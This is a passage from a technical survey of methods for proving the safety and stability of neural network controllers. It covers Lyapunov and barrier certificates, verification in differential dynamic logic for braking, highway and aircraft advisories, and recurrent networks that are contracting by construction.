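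Linear bounds keep some of the connection between the two sides, but they still have trouble at the equilibrium, where a linear lower bound on F can't exceed 0. If the equilibrium is in the interior of the box, the only such bound that is nowhere negative is 0 throughout, so the method would have to produce exactly that function. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, changed the splitting rule to favour cuts through the equilibrium. The equilibrium then lies at a corner of the smaller boxes, so a sloping bound can succeed.

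Another remedy is to skip the check in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Li and colleagues check the decrease only where V is between two constants c₁ and c₂. This proves that every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ eventually enters the smaller set V ≤ c₁ and stays there, but not that it converges to the equilibrium. One of their code examples instead allows the decrease condition to be violated by up to 10⁻⁶, with κ = 0.1. V(x′) is then at most 0.9·V(x) + 10⁻⁶, so in the long run V settles at or below 10⁻⁵.

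### Keeping the level set inside the tested box

The verifier checks only states inside the box, so the proof no longer covers a run once it leaves the box. A decreasing V is not enough to keep the run inside. For example, if V = x² + 4y² and the box is the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, the sublevel set V ≤ 4 is an ellipse that extends outside the square to x = ±2. A step from (0, 0.9) to (1.5, 0) lowers V from 3.24 to 2.25 but ends in a state the verifier never checked, and V may rise again from there.

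Earlier methods proved the decrease in the whole box and then took the largest level set that fitted inside, which discards much of the box. In an example from Yang and colleagues, every step multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.9, and V is the squared distance from the centre. Every run that starts in the square stays in it and converges, but the largest level set that fits is a disc covering 79% of the area. In six dimensions, the same construction keeps 8% of the volume. In discrete time, a level set inside the box may not be invariant, because V could also be low somewhere outside the box and a single step could jump there.

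Yang and colleagues use the part of a level set that lies in the box, and check that each state x in the box satisfies one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the level set and needs no guarantee;
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x′ is also in the box.

The states in the box with V < ρ then form an inductive invariant. Together with positivity of V, this also proves that every run starting there converges to the target, so the set is part of the region of attraction (all states from which the system converges). The program uses bisection to find the largest ρ that passes. In continuous time a state can't jump, so Li and colleagues instead check that the direction of motion doesn't point outwards wherever the level set meets an edge of the box.

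The new condition also made training easier. When training a controller for a quadrotor drone moving in a plane, a gradient search always found violations of the old condition, which required a decrease throughout the box. With the new condition, the search soon found none. Yang and colleagues relied on this search during training and ran the verifier only at the end, which took far less computation than running a verifier in every round.

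### Controllers that see only part of the state

A controller often can't measure everything it needs. Yang and colleagues trained a pendulum controller that observes only the angle, and a quadrotor controller that receives lidar distances along six rays. In both cases an observer network maintains an estimate of the full state. It predicts the next state from the current estimate, then corrects the prediction based on the difference between the expected and actual measurements.

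The controller carries its state estimate from one step to the next, so the invariant must cover the estimate as well. Yang and colleagues defined V on pairs of a true state and an estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions. If V decreases, the physical system converges and the estimate becomes correct. V was positive by construction, so the verifier had to check only that V decreases and that the condition at the edge of the box holds.

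| System | What the controller observes | Dimensions in the proof | Verification time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | full state | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a plane | full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a plane | six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The pendulum with partial observations also had a motor that could supply only a third of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. Earlier studies allowed more than eight times that torque. These were the first formally verified neural certificates for controllers with partial observations, but they assume perfect sensors and an exact model, so the only uncertainty is in the starting state and the first estimate.

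Yang and colleagues also ran their verifier on controllers from an earlier study. It took 129 seconds instead of 448 on a cart-pole, and it found larger invariant sets for a pendulum and a path-following vehicle. They discovered that the earlier verifier had skipped parts of the box for a six-dimensional model of a vertical-takeoff aircraft, and that a corrected version failed on this system. A published certificate can therefore be wrong even if its theory is right, so it is worth checking again with a different verifier.

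### Faster verification in 2026

Li and colleagues criticise training on counterexamples alone because it often needs a carefully chosen starting point and may produce networks that satisfy the conditions but are hard to verify. They recommend certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the loss. These bounds are computed with ordinary differentiable operations, so gradient descent can directly raise the proven lower bound on F. During training, the program divides the box into smaller ones and further splits those where the bound remains negative. For the planar quadrotor, the resulting model took a fifth of the time to verify.

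A Lyapunov function V that is a ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of flat-sided regions. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists these regions in parallel, over 150 times faster than competing tools, and checks each one separately. To prove that V is positive away from the equilibrium, it is enough to check the corners of the regions. The slope of V is constant within each region, so only the equations of motion are still nonlinear in the decrease condition. Checking each region separately avoids bounding V and the dynamics together, which gives bounds that loosen quickly over a large set of states.

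Yarbrough and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable system that always converges but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. An eight-neuron candidate for V divides the tested square into 16 regions and violates the conditions in ten of them. These violations are faults in the candidate, not the system, and the training program uses their locations to improve the candidate. The approach is limited because the number of regions can grow quickly with the size of the network. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such functions is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

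*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network designs that guarantee a positive V, then enlarges the certified region after training without changing the networks. It leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies linear bounds to barrier conditions. High dimension is still the main obstacle, because halving a box along every axis produces 256 smaller boxes in eight dimensions and about a million in twenty.

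### When the model is wrong

All these proofs concern equations, and the real system may behave differently. The docking equations, for example, are a linear approximation of orbital motion and assume that the thrusters deliver exactly the commanded force. A certificate can allow for such differences if someone can bound them. Let w stand for the disturbance at one step, including any model error, and suppose the verifier proves

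V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ measures the effect of the disturbance and never exceeds v. From a state with V ≤ ρ, the next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + v, which is no more than ρ as long as v ≤ κρ. The level set is then invariant under every permitted disturbance, provided that no step leaves the box. Li and colleagues give a version of this result that α,β-CROWN can check by treating w as an extra input.

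The resulting convergence is weaker. Repeated disturbances can keep pushing the state away from the target, so V only settles at or below v/κ. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) prove a similar result in continuous time, with a bound on the disturbance that may vary with the state. If V decreases under the worst permitted disturbance everywhere outside a small ball around the target, the state ends up within a fixed distance of the target. Without disturbances, the ball can shrink to a point, which gives ordinary convergence. Wei and colleagues tested the method in simulation on six systems, including a cart-pole, a planar quadrotor and a robot arm.

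By this standard, the docking certificates tolerate very little error. If V changes by at most 1 per metre, an error of more than 10⁻⁷ metres in the next position could cancel the proven decrease. A thrust error of 0.01 newtons moves a 12-kilogram spacecraft about 0.4 millimetres in one second. The proof guarantees a decrease of only ε, although the training target was 1000ε and the actual decrease may be much larger than ε in most states. Requiring a larger decrease would make the result more robust but probably harder to obtain.

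The bound on the disturbance is a claim about the physical world, so no verifier can establish it. One can base the bound on measurements, or use measurements to construct the model itself. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) takes the second approach for an iron ball held up by a magnet, and the solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout the tested region. How well such a proof applies to the physical system depends on the data and the functions used to fit them.

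### Random disturbances

Some disturbances have no useful upper bound. If gusts of wind follow a normal distribution, an arbitrarily strong one is possible, and no bounded level set is invariant. A stochastic certificate instead limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Suppose V is never negative, is at most β in the initial states and at least α in the unsafe ones, and that its expected value after a step is never higher than its current value, which makes it a supermartingale. If each run is stopped as soon as V reaches α, the average of V over all runs still can't exceed β, so at most a fraction β/α of them can reach α.

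With β = 1 and α = 100, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is therefore at most 1%. In the docking certificates, α is only 10⁻⁵ above β. That gap is enough for a proof when the system has no randomness, but here it would give a useless bound of 99.999%. If the expected value may rise by up to c per step, the bound for T steps becomes (β + cT)/α. With c = 0.001, this bound reaches 2% after 1,000 steps and exceeds 100% after 100,000, so it gives no guarantee for an endless run.

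Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas developed barrier certificates for worst-case and stochastic safety. Chatterjee and colleagues later combined a learner and a verifier to train controllers and certificates for stochastic systems. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) cites both, and *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) compares methods for stochastic systems in discrete time. The conditions on a stochastic certificate are harder to check than a condition on a single next state, because the verifier has to bound an average over all possible disturbances for every state in the region.

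## Proving the control loop by hand and checking the network against it

In the previous section, training produced the invariant. For many physical systems, a person can write one down from the physics instead. For a car approaching an obstacle, a good invariant is the set of states from which the car can still brake in time. Someone then proves that the car never leaves this set if each control decision meets a certain condition, and a network verifier checks that the network's decisions meet that condition in every state of the set. The verifier only has to consider one decision at a time, because the proof about the car covers any sequence of decisions that meet the condition.

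### A braking example

Suppose a car is d metres from an obstacle and approaches it at v metres per second. It can brake at b = 5 m/s², and its controller chooses a new acceleration a at least every T = 0.5 seconds. Full braking from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, so the candidate invariant is

v ≥ 0 and v²/(2b) ≤ d.

The claim to prove, d ≥ 0, isn't inductive by itself, because a car one metre away at 20 m/s satisfies it and then crashes.

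The invariant also determines which accelerations the controller may choose. After T seconds, the speed is v + aT and the car has covered vT + aT²/2 metres. It is still in the set if

(v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d − vT − aT²/2.

The table gives the largest permitted acceleration at 20 m/s, where the stopping distance is 40 metres.

| Distance left | Largest permitted acceleration (m/s², rounded down) |
| --- | --- |
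| 35 m | none, since the car can no longer stop in time |
| 40 m | −5 (full braking) |
| 45 m | −2.43 |
| 50 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 4.47 |

When a = −b, the condition reduces to the invariant itself, so full braking is permitted everywhere in the set and the controller always has a permitted action. Checking the end of each interval is enough, because the distance covered plus the remaining stopping distance never decreases while the car moves forward.

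The formula can be wrong in one case, when the car stops before the next decision. It continues the motion past the stop, as if the car then reversed. For example, it accepts braking at 4 m/s² for a car at 1 m/s with 0.11 metres left, but that car needs 0.125 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. This case therefore needs its own condition, v²/(2|a|) ≤ d. Such cases are easy to miss on paper, which is a good reason to have a program check the proof.

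### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed, extends Hoare's way of reasoning about loops to programs that include physical motion. In the example, the loop body chooses any permitted acceleration and then lets distance and speed follow the equations of motion for at most T seconds. The safety claim is

v ≥ 0 ∧ v²/(2b) ≤ d → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0.

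The asterisk means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The proof uses a loop invariant and the three obligations from the first section. KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for this logic. The user supplies the invariant and guides the proof, and the program checks each step. The constants can remain symbols, so one proof covers all values of b and T.

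The "control" part describes a range of permitted actions, called a control envelope. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to replace this envelope with a network. An existing tool, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to the actions permitted there. The verifier then searches for a state in the invariant where the network's action violates this formula. Teuber and colleagues prove that if no such state exists, the loop containing the network is safe for all time. The search must stay inside the invariant because outside it (at 35 metres in the table) even a perfect network would fail.

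The formula contains squares, and most verifiers accept only linear conditions. N³V, a program by Teuber and colleagues, replaces each curve with straight pieces, divides the inputs into regions and passes each region to an existing verifier. The straight pieces can cause false alarms. In the example, the stopping distance v²/10 is never less than 2v − 10. If N³V used this line alone, it would also examine a car 35 metres away at 20 m/s, since 2·20 − 10 is only 30, and would report a violation that no controller could avoid. It therefore checks each violation against the exact formula. A ReLU network is linear within a region containing the violation, so this second check involves only the network's few inputs, not its neurons.

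### Cruise control and collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues first tested their method on a car following another that drives at constant speed, with a controller that makes a decision at least every 0.1 seconds. They set the maximum braking to 100, which would be about ten times gravity if the units are metres and seconds, so the example tests the method more than it models a real car. They analysed two networks, one with two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and one with four, and each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds.

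The larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. Two more rounds of training, with some runs starting in the unsafe regions, removed all violations except at distances below 0.08. The proof no longer covers a run that enters this remaining region, so Teuber and colleagues suggest that an emergency brake take over there.

They also tried bounded-time tools on 0.009% of the same state space. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, and three other tools gave no answer. N³V took 124 seconds to verify the retrained network for unlimited time on the whole range except that corner. The comparison favours N³V because it starts with an invariant that someone has already proved.

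The largest networks in the study give pilots climb and descent advisories. There is one network for each previous advisory, each with six layers of 45 neurons. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved an envelope and an invariant for this task. Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks against them, for an intruder in level flight and without "clear of conflict" advisories.

The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, in 17 and 21 minutes. The other six failed. Listing all their violations took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network and gave between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. In one case, a network reverses an advisory to climb, and six seconds later the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The whole system is not safe even though two networks passed, because after a new advisory, one of the six that failed may make the next decision.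 When the intruder also climbed or descended, the two networks that had passed also had violations.

In a third case, a network trained to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in random wind flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. Testing missed the problem because random wind almost never produces the sequence of gusts that causes a crash.

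### A car on a highway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the method to a car that follows another in a single lane. The car ahead may brake or accelerate at any time. The invariant requires that the cars would still stop at least a car length apart if the controlled car braked as weakly as the specification allows and the one ahead braked as hard as it can. If these braking rates were 5 and 8 m/s² and both cars drove at 20 m/s, they would need 40 and 25 metres to stop, so their positions would have to differ by more than 15 metres plus a car length.

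The network chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues trained two networks and ran NCubeV (another name for N³V) on each. They then started simulations from a sample state in each region with violations.

| | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regions with violations | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to list them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
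| Crashes when the car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Neither network has a safety proof. The first had rarely met a car that braked hard during training, so for the second, Prebet and colleagues made emergency braking common and started most runs inside the invariant. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons. It then completed 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash, and the verifier still found thousands of states from which it crashes. (The numbers of regions don't show how much of the state space is unsafe, since regions vary in size.)

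In 221 of the second network's simulations, the car crashed even under full braking, which the proof rules out. Prebet and colleagues traced this to the simulator's coarse time steps. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained.

A network that fails verification can still drive if a program checks each of its decisions against the same condition. Behind a hard-braking car, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs on its own but never crashed with either of two safeguards. One safeguard replaces a forbidden action with braking, and the other picks the permitted action that the network rates highest. With either safeguard, the invariant holds whatever the network does, but the check has to run at every decision and a safe action must always be available.

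### Conditions that are linear from the start

Sometimes the condition on the network contains no squares, and an ordinary verifier is enough. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give the example of a car in a crosswind. Let p be its distance from the middle of the road, v its sideways speed and w the wind. At each step the wind changes by at most 1, the car moves sideways by v plus the new wind, and the network adds a correction c to v. The network sees only the new and old position readings, s′ and s, each wrong by at most 0.25. For all readings between −3.25 and 3.25, it must satisfy

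|c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

The conditions |p + v + w| < 2 and |p| < 3 together form an invariant. The next position p′ is p + v + w plus the change in the wind, so it stays within 3 of the middle. The new value of p + v + w equals c + 2p′ − p. Sensor errors can make this differ from c + 2s′ − s by at most 0.75, so its absolute value is again below 2. The car therefore stays on the road indefinitely, although the network is not given the wind or the sideways speed.

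Daggitt and colleagues object that Teuber and colleagues joined their two proofs on paper, so no program checked that the condition proved for the network was the one the safety proof assumes. Daggitt and colleagues' language, Vehicle, generates both the verifier's queries and the theorem prover's assumption from a single text. They used it to prove the wind example in four theorem provers.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses Vehicle for a network that doses an antibiotic. The invariant is that the drug's concentration in the blood stays at or below a safe limit. The network must choose each dose so that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak does not exceed this limit. With a limit of 20 and a current concentration of 14, for example, a new dose may add at most 6 at its peak. The peak is proportional to the dose, which makes the condition linear even though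 the concentration rises and falls exponentially. Each dose must peak before the next one is given, so that whatever remains of earlier doses only declines. Marabou proved the condition for a network with layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and the rest of the proof takes about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq.

This proof guarantees only that there is no overdose. A network that gave almost no drug would also pass, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients. The proof also relies on Marabou's result, which Rocq does not check.

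### What someone has to know and measure

Braking is an easy case because one action is always safe and physics gives the stopping distance. For a system with no such action, finding the invariant may be the hardest part of the proof. KeYmaera X ran the highway proofs in about three minutes, but that doesn't include the time people spent finding the invariants. An invariant set that is smaller than necessary also restricts the network by forbidding harmless actions. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates part of the search by computing a series of invariants together with the actions that each permits.

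The model must also match the system that runs. In the simulator supplied with the highway task, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 therefore speeds up to 15 when it "brakes". Prebet and colleagues had to train new networks with direct control of the brake before their proof could apply.

Ishii found a similar gap in a controller without a neural network in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which studies the open-source driving system Autoware. Trigonometric functions in the detailed model made the proof difficult in KeYmaera X, so Ishii proved a simpler model and compared it with the software in simulated drives. The vehicle came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s of its targets. These figures come from recorded runs, so they don't prove that the software behaves like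 the model on every road.

Finally, the controller must observe the state well enough to tell which actions are permitted. In the braking example, suppose the distance reading may be wrong by 2 metres and the speed reading by 0.5 m/s. At a measured 20 m/s, the car may be going as fast as 20.5 m/s, and keeping that speed until the next decision requires 52.3 metres. The measured distance must then be at least 54.3 metres instead of 50.

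Quantities that no sensor measures are harder to deal with. Mitsch and Platzer address them in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), noting that a model's accuracy may depend on them. In the highway example, the original invariant uses both cars' accelerations and the time since the network's last decision, but the network receives none of these. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that, under their assumptions about the surrounding software, an equivalent condition needs only the positions, the speeds and the network's outputs.

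## Recurrent networks that are stable by construction

Most of the proofs so far start with a network and then look for an invariant. Another approach is to restrict the weights during training so that an invariant must exist. A recurrent network is contracting if any two runs that receive the same inputs approach each other at a fixed rate, whatever memories they start with. If the inputs are bounded, the memory of such a network stays within a constant bound that can be calculated from two numbers, without a search.

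### Contraction, incremental stability and gain

Write one step of the network as h' = φ(h, x), where h is the memory and x the new input. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call the network stable if there is a λ below 1 such that

‖φ(h, x) − φ(g, x)‖ ≤ λ·‖h − g‖

for all memories h and g and every input x. (The double bars stand for the length of a vector.) Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, use a looser definition of contraction: after t steps, the distance between the runs is at most K·αᵗ times the initial distance, with α below 1. If K is greater than 1, the runs may move apart at first.

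Incremental stability also covers runs whose inputs differ. Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, require the distance between two runs to stay below the sum of a term that fades with time and a term that depends on the largest difference between the inputs. For the memory cell h' = ReLU(h/2 + x), this sum is the initial distance divided by 2ᵗ, plus twice the largest input difference. A weaker property, input-to-state stability, limits only the size of the memory in a single run.

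The size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all steps. In *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025), a network that starts with an empty memory has gain at most γ if, for every input, the size of its output is at most γ times the size of the input. Applying the same condition to the differences between two runs gives an incremental gain, also called a Lipschitz bound.

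These properties are easy to confuse, and four single cells are enough to separate them. In the table, the output is the memory itself.

| Cell | Contracting | Constant bound for bounded inputs | Finite gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h' = ReLU(h/2 + x) | yes | yes | yes, 2 |
| h' = ReLU(h/2 + x + 1) | yes | yes | no |
| h' = 2·ReLU(h − 1) − 2·ReLU(h − 3/2) + x | no | yes | yes, at most 3 |
| h' = ReLU(h + x) | no | no | no |

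The second cell has no finite gain because its memory tends to 2 even if the input is always 0, so the output has infinite size. Its incremental gain is still 2. The third cell isn't contracting because, with the input held at 0.8, a memory of 0.8 stays at 0.8 and a memory of 1.8 stays at 1.8.

### A constant bound and a fading memory

Suppose a network contracts by a factor λ at each step, and let M be the largest memory that a permitted input can produce in one step from h = 0. Then

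‖φ(h, x)‖ ≤ ‖φ(h, x) − φ(0, x)‖ + ‖φ(0, x)‖ ≤ λ·‖h‖ + M.

If ‖h‖ is at most M/(1 − λ), the right-hand side is at most λM/(1 − λ) + M = M/(1 − λ). A state inside the ball of that radius therefore remains there after every step, so the ball is an inductive invariant for any initial state inside it.

For the cell h' = ReLU(h/2 + x) with inputs between −3 and 3, λ is 1/2 and M is 3, so the radius is 6. RnnVerify's template could not express this constant bound. Starting outside the ball matters little, because the excess over 6 at least halves at every step. From h = 100, the memory is below 7 after seven steps.

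Miller and Hardt derive the same kind of bound for tanh networks, but it is often less useful because tanh already keeps every entry of the memory between −1 and 1. With λ = 0.99, the ball's radius is 100 times the largest weighted input, so the ball may well contain the whole box of values that tanh allows.

The second consequence of contraction is that old inputs lose their influence geometrically. Two runs with different pasts that then receive the same k inputs end up at most λᵏ times as far apart as before. In the example, ten steps shrink any difference at least 1,024-fold, so two memories between 0 and 6 end up less than 0.006 apart. The difference can also disappear in one step, because an input of −3 sends every memory in this range to 0.

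Miller and Hardt conclude that a feedforward network can imitate a stable recurrent one by reading only the last k inputs and starting from an empty memory. For the cell, reading the last ten inputs keeps the error below 0.01. If rounding shifts the memory by up to ε at every step, the accumulated error never exceeds ε/(1 − λ), which is 2ε for the cell.

### Limits on the weights

A recurrent network with the step h' = tanh(W·h + U·x) is contracting if ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, is below 1, because tanh, like ReLU, never moves two numbers further apart. Miller and Hardt enforced this limit by projection, computing the stretching factors of W (its singular values) after each gradient update and reducing any that were too large. For long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), they had to limit the rows of several weight matrices, which they call fairly restrictive.

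Bonassi and colleagues describe a soft constraint, which adds a penalty to the training loss when a stability condition fails. The penalty does not guarantee that the final weights meet the condition, so someone has to check them.

The limit on ‖W‖ also rules out some networks that are contracting. The two-variable example from the first section (x' = ReLU(y), y' = ReLU(x)/2) has ‖W‖ = 1, because a difference in y alone can become an equally large difference in x, although the next step then halves it. If we measure the distance between two runs as the square root of Δx² + 2Δy², every step divides it by at least √2. This weighted distance is a Lyapunov function for the difference between two runs. Its level sets are ellipses, so it gives an elliptical invariant instead of a disc.

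In *Contracting Neural Networks*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) give matrix inequalities that test whether a suitable weighted distance exists. They also use the fact that ReLU, tanh and sigmoid never decrease as their input rises, which allows more weight matrices. A single continuous-time neuron whose state x changes at the rate −x + ReLU(w·x + u) shows the difference. If one knows only that the activation never increases distances, contraction is guaranteed only for w between −1 and 1. Because ReLU also never decreases, the neuron is contracting for any w below 1, including −5. However, if the neuron is simulated in steps of length δ, the simulated step with w = −5 is contracting only if δ is below 1/3.

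For these continuous-time networks, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) gives a formula that converts freely chosen matrices into a weight matrix W. The formula produces exactly the weight matrices that satisfy the inequality, so gradient descent can change the freely chosen matrices in any way without losing contraction. *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) builds in contraction using other measures of distance, either the sum of the absolute differences or the largest absolute difference. These are easier to compute with, but they exclude some stable systems, such as a two-dimensional oscillation that dies out slowly, like that of a lightly damped spring.

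A network that estimates the state of a physical system also needs contraction, because it starts from a wrong guess whose effect must fade. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) notes that a standard gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, does not guarantee contraction. The paper replaces the unit's update with the rate of change −2.5·z + r·n, where z is the memory and the unit computes r and n from z and the input. The first term pulls all runs together, but r·n also depends on z and can push runs apart if its weights are large, so the guarantee also requires a limit on those weights. The paper gives −2.5 as an upper bound on the contraction rate for every memory and input, but the rates measured on the trained network exceed that bound, averaging −2.18. They are still well below 0, but they come from only 26,888 recorded time steps, not every possible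 state.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay and colleagues combine a linear system with a layer of neurons. Leaving out the constant terms, one step is

x' = A·x + B₁·w + B₂·u, where w = σ(D₁₁·w + C₁·x + D₁₂·u).

Here x is the memory, u the input and σ an activation function such as ReLU. The neurons' outputs w appear on both sides of the equation, so the program must solve for an equilibrium at each step, which gives the network its name. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones and the program can compute them in order. The design includes deep feedforward networks, all stable linear systems and earlier families of contracting recurrent networks as special cases.

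The conditions for contraction are simplest in a faster successor, which Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, obtained by setting D₁₁ to 0 and replacing σ with a deep network that never increases distances. The network is contracting if there are an invertible matrix E and a positive definite matrix P such that

[E + Eᵀ − P, (EA)ᵀ; EA, P] ≻ [C₁ᵀC₁, 0; 0, (EB₁)(EB₁)ᵀ].

The semicolons separate rows of blocks, and ≻ means that the left side minus the right side has only positive eigenvalues. If the network has a single memory value, A, B₁ and C₁ are numbers a, b and c, and the inequality becomes |a| + |b|·|c| < 1. The linear part passes on a fraction |a| of any difference between two runs, and the path through the deep network adds at most |b|·|c| times that difference.

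Instead of searching for matrices that satisfy the inequality, Barbara and colleagues build the left-hand side, H, so that it always does. The training program freely chooses matrices X, Y, G and C₁, then computes

H = XᵀX + εI + [C₁ᵀC₁, 0; 0, GGᵀ],

where ε is a small positive constant. XᵀX never has a negative eigenvalue, so the inequality holds automatically. The program then reads off the weights from the blocks of H:

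E = (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + Y − Yᵀ)/2, A = E⁻¹H₂₁, B₁ = E⁻¹G.

Suppose XᵀX is [1, 1; 1, 2], G and C₁ are both 1, and ε is negligible. Then H is [2, 1; 1, 3] and E is 2.5, so a and b are both 0.4, and |a| + |b|·|c| is 0.8. If training raises G and C₁ to 10, E rises to 101.5 and the sum is about 0.995, still below 1. No gradient step, however large, can break the condition. Recurrent equilibrium networks use the same construction with an extra row and column of blocks for σ. Barbara and colleagues report that their version trains and runs up to ten times faster with similar accuracy.

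Revay and colleagues also extended the construction to prescribe an incremental gain. They trained networks with about 118,000 parameters to predict vibrations measured on an F-16, then used gradient ascent on pairs of inputs to look for the networks' greatest sensitivity.

| Prescribed bound on incremental gain | Largest sensitivity found | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
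| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none (contraction only) | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The tight bounds are close to the sensitivity found, so they have little slack, but imposing the tightest one almost doubles the error. Requiring only contraction sacrificed little accuracy in this test. The equilibrium networks with loose bounds were slightly more accurate than an LSTM of the same size, and an ordinary recurrent network was typically about ten times as sensitive. An earlier contracting design by some of the same researchers had an error of 24%, so the equilibrium layer recovered much of the accuracy lost to the older restriction.

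### State-space layers with a prescribed gain

Structured state-space models keep the recurrent part of each layer linear and apply a nonlinear function afterwards. If the linear part has a diagonal matrix, a graphics processor can compute a long sequence in parallel instead of one step at a time. Massai and colleagues designed such a model, L2RU, so that its gain can't exceed a number chosen in advance.

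Each layer's linear part has gain at most γᵢ, and its nonlinear function has gain at most ζᵢ. The layer then adds its input to the result, so its total gain is at most γᵢζᵢ + 1. These bounds multiply across layers. Three layers with γᵢζᵢ = 1 in each, for example, have a combined bound of 8, so the program scales down the final output matrix to keep the overall bound fixed while training adjusts everything else.

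There are two ways to construct the linear part. The first uses a dense matrix and can represent almost every linear system with the permitted gain, provided that the input, memory and output have the same dimension, but the program must simulate it step by step. The second uses a diagonal matrix, which allows parallel computation, but it relies on a stricter condition and cannot represent some permitted systems. In one test, Massai and colleagues trained both to imitate a linear system with a gain of 3. The dense version recovered the correct gain with a limit slightly above 3, but the diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 even with a limit of 12.

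They also tested complete models on a standard benchmark with two connected water tanks. The dense version had a test error of 0.316 and took 83 seconds to train, while the diagonal version had an error of 0.430 and took 13 seconds. These errors would rank roughly 6th and 16th among the published results, so a model with a guaranteed gain can be competitively accurate, at least on a small physical system.

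### Bounding the sensitivity of a trained network

One can also compute a Lipschitz bound for a recurrent network after training by unrolling it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) bounds how much the final output can change relative to changes in the whole input sequence and the initial memory. The method uses only the fact that each activation function's slope lies in a known range, which makes computing the bound a convex optimisation problem.

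They trained 100 networks to predict the water levels in three connected tanks and compared these upper bounds with the worst changes that gradient ascent could find. The two differed by less than 1% for one step and by about 30% for long sequences. Even with ten million pairs of inputs, random testing produced estimates clearly below what gradient ascent found, and the gap grew with the length of the sequence.

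Without stability, a recurrent network may have no bound that holds for all sequence lengths. For the accumulating cell h' = ReLU(h + x), the bound over N steps is √(N + 1), which is about 10 for 100 steps and keeps growing. For h' = ReLU(h/2 + x), the bound never exceeds √(4/3), about 1.15. Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore did not stop training until ‖W‖ was below 1.

### A stable controller in a loop

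A contracting controller can still destabilise a plant, because each feeds the other. The small-gain theorem gives a condition that rules this out. Let y be the plant's output and u the controller's. Suppose the plant has gain at most p and the controller at most c, with terms r and s for their initial states:

‖y‖ ≤ p·‖u‖ + r and ‖u‖ ≤ c·‖y‖ + s.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives ‖y‖ ≤ pc·‖y‖ + ps + r. If pc is below 1, then

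‖y‖ ≤ (r + ps)/(1 − pc).

The calculation holds for the first T steps for any T, so we don't need to assume that the whole signal has finite size. With p = 4, c = 0.2, r = 1 and s = 0, the size of the output is at most 5. No single value can exceed the size of the whole signal, so the output stays within 5 at every step. It also converges to zero.

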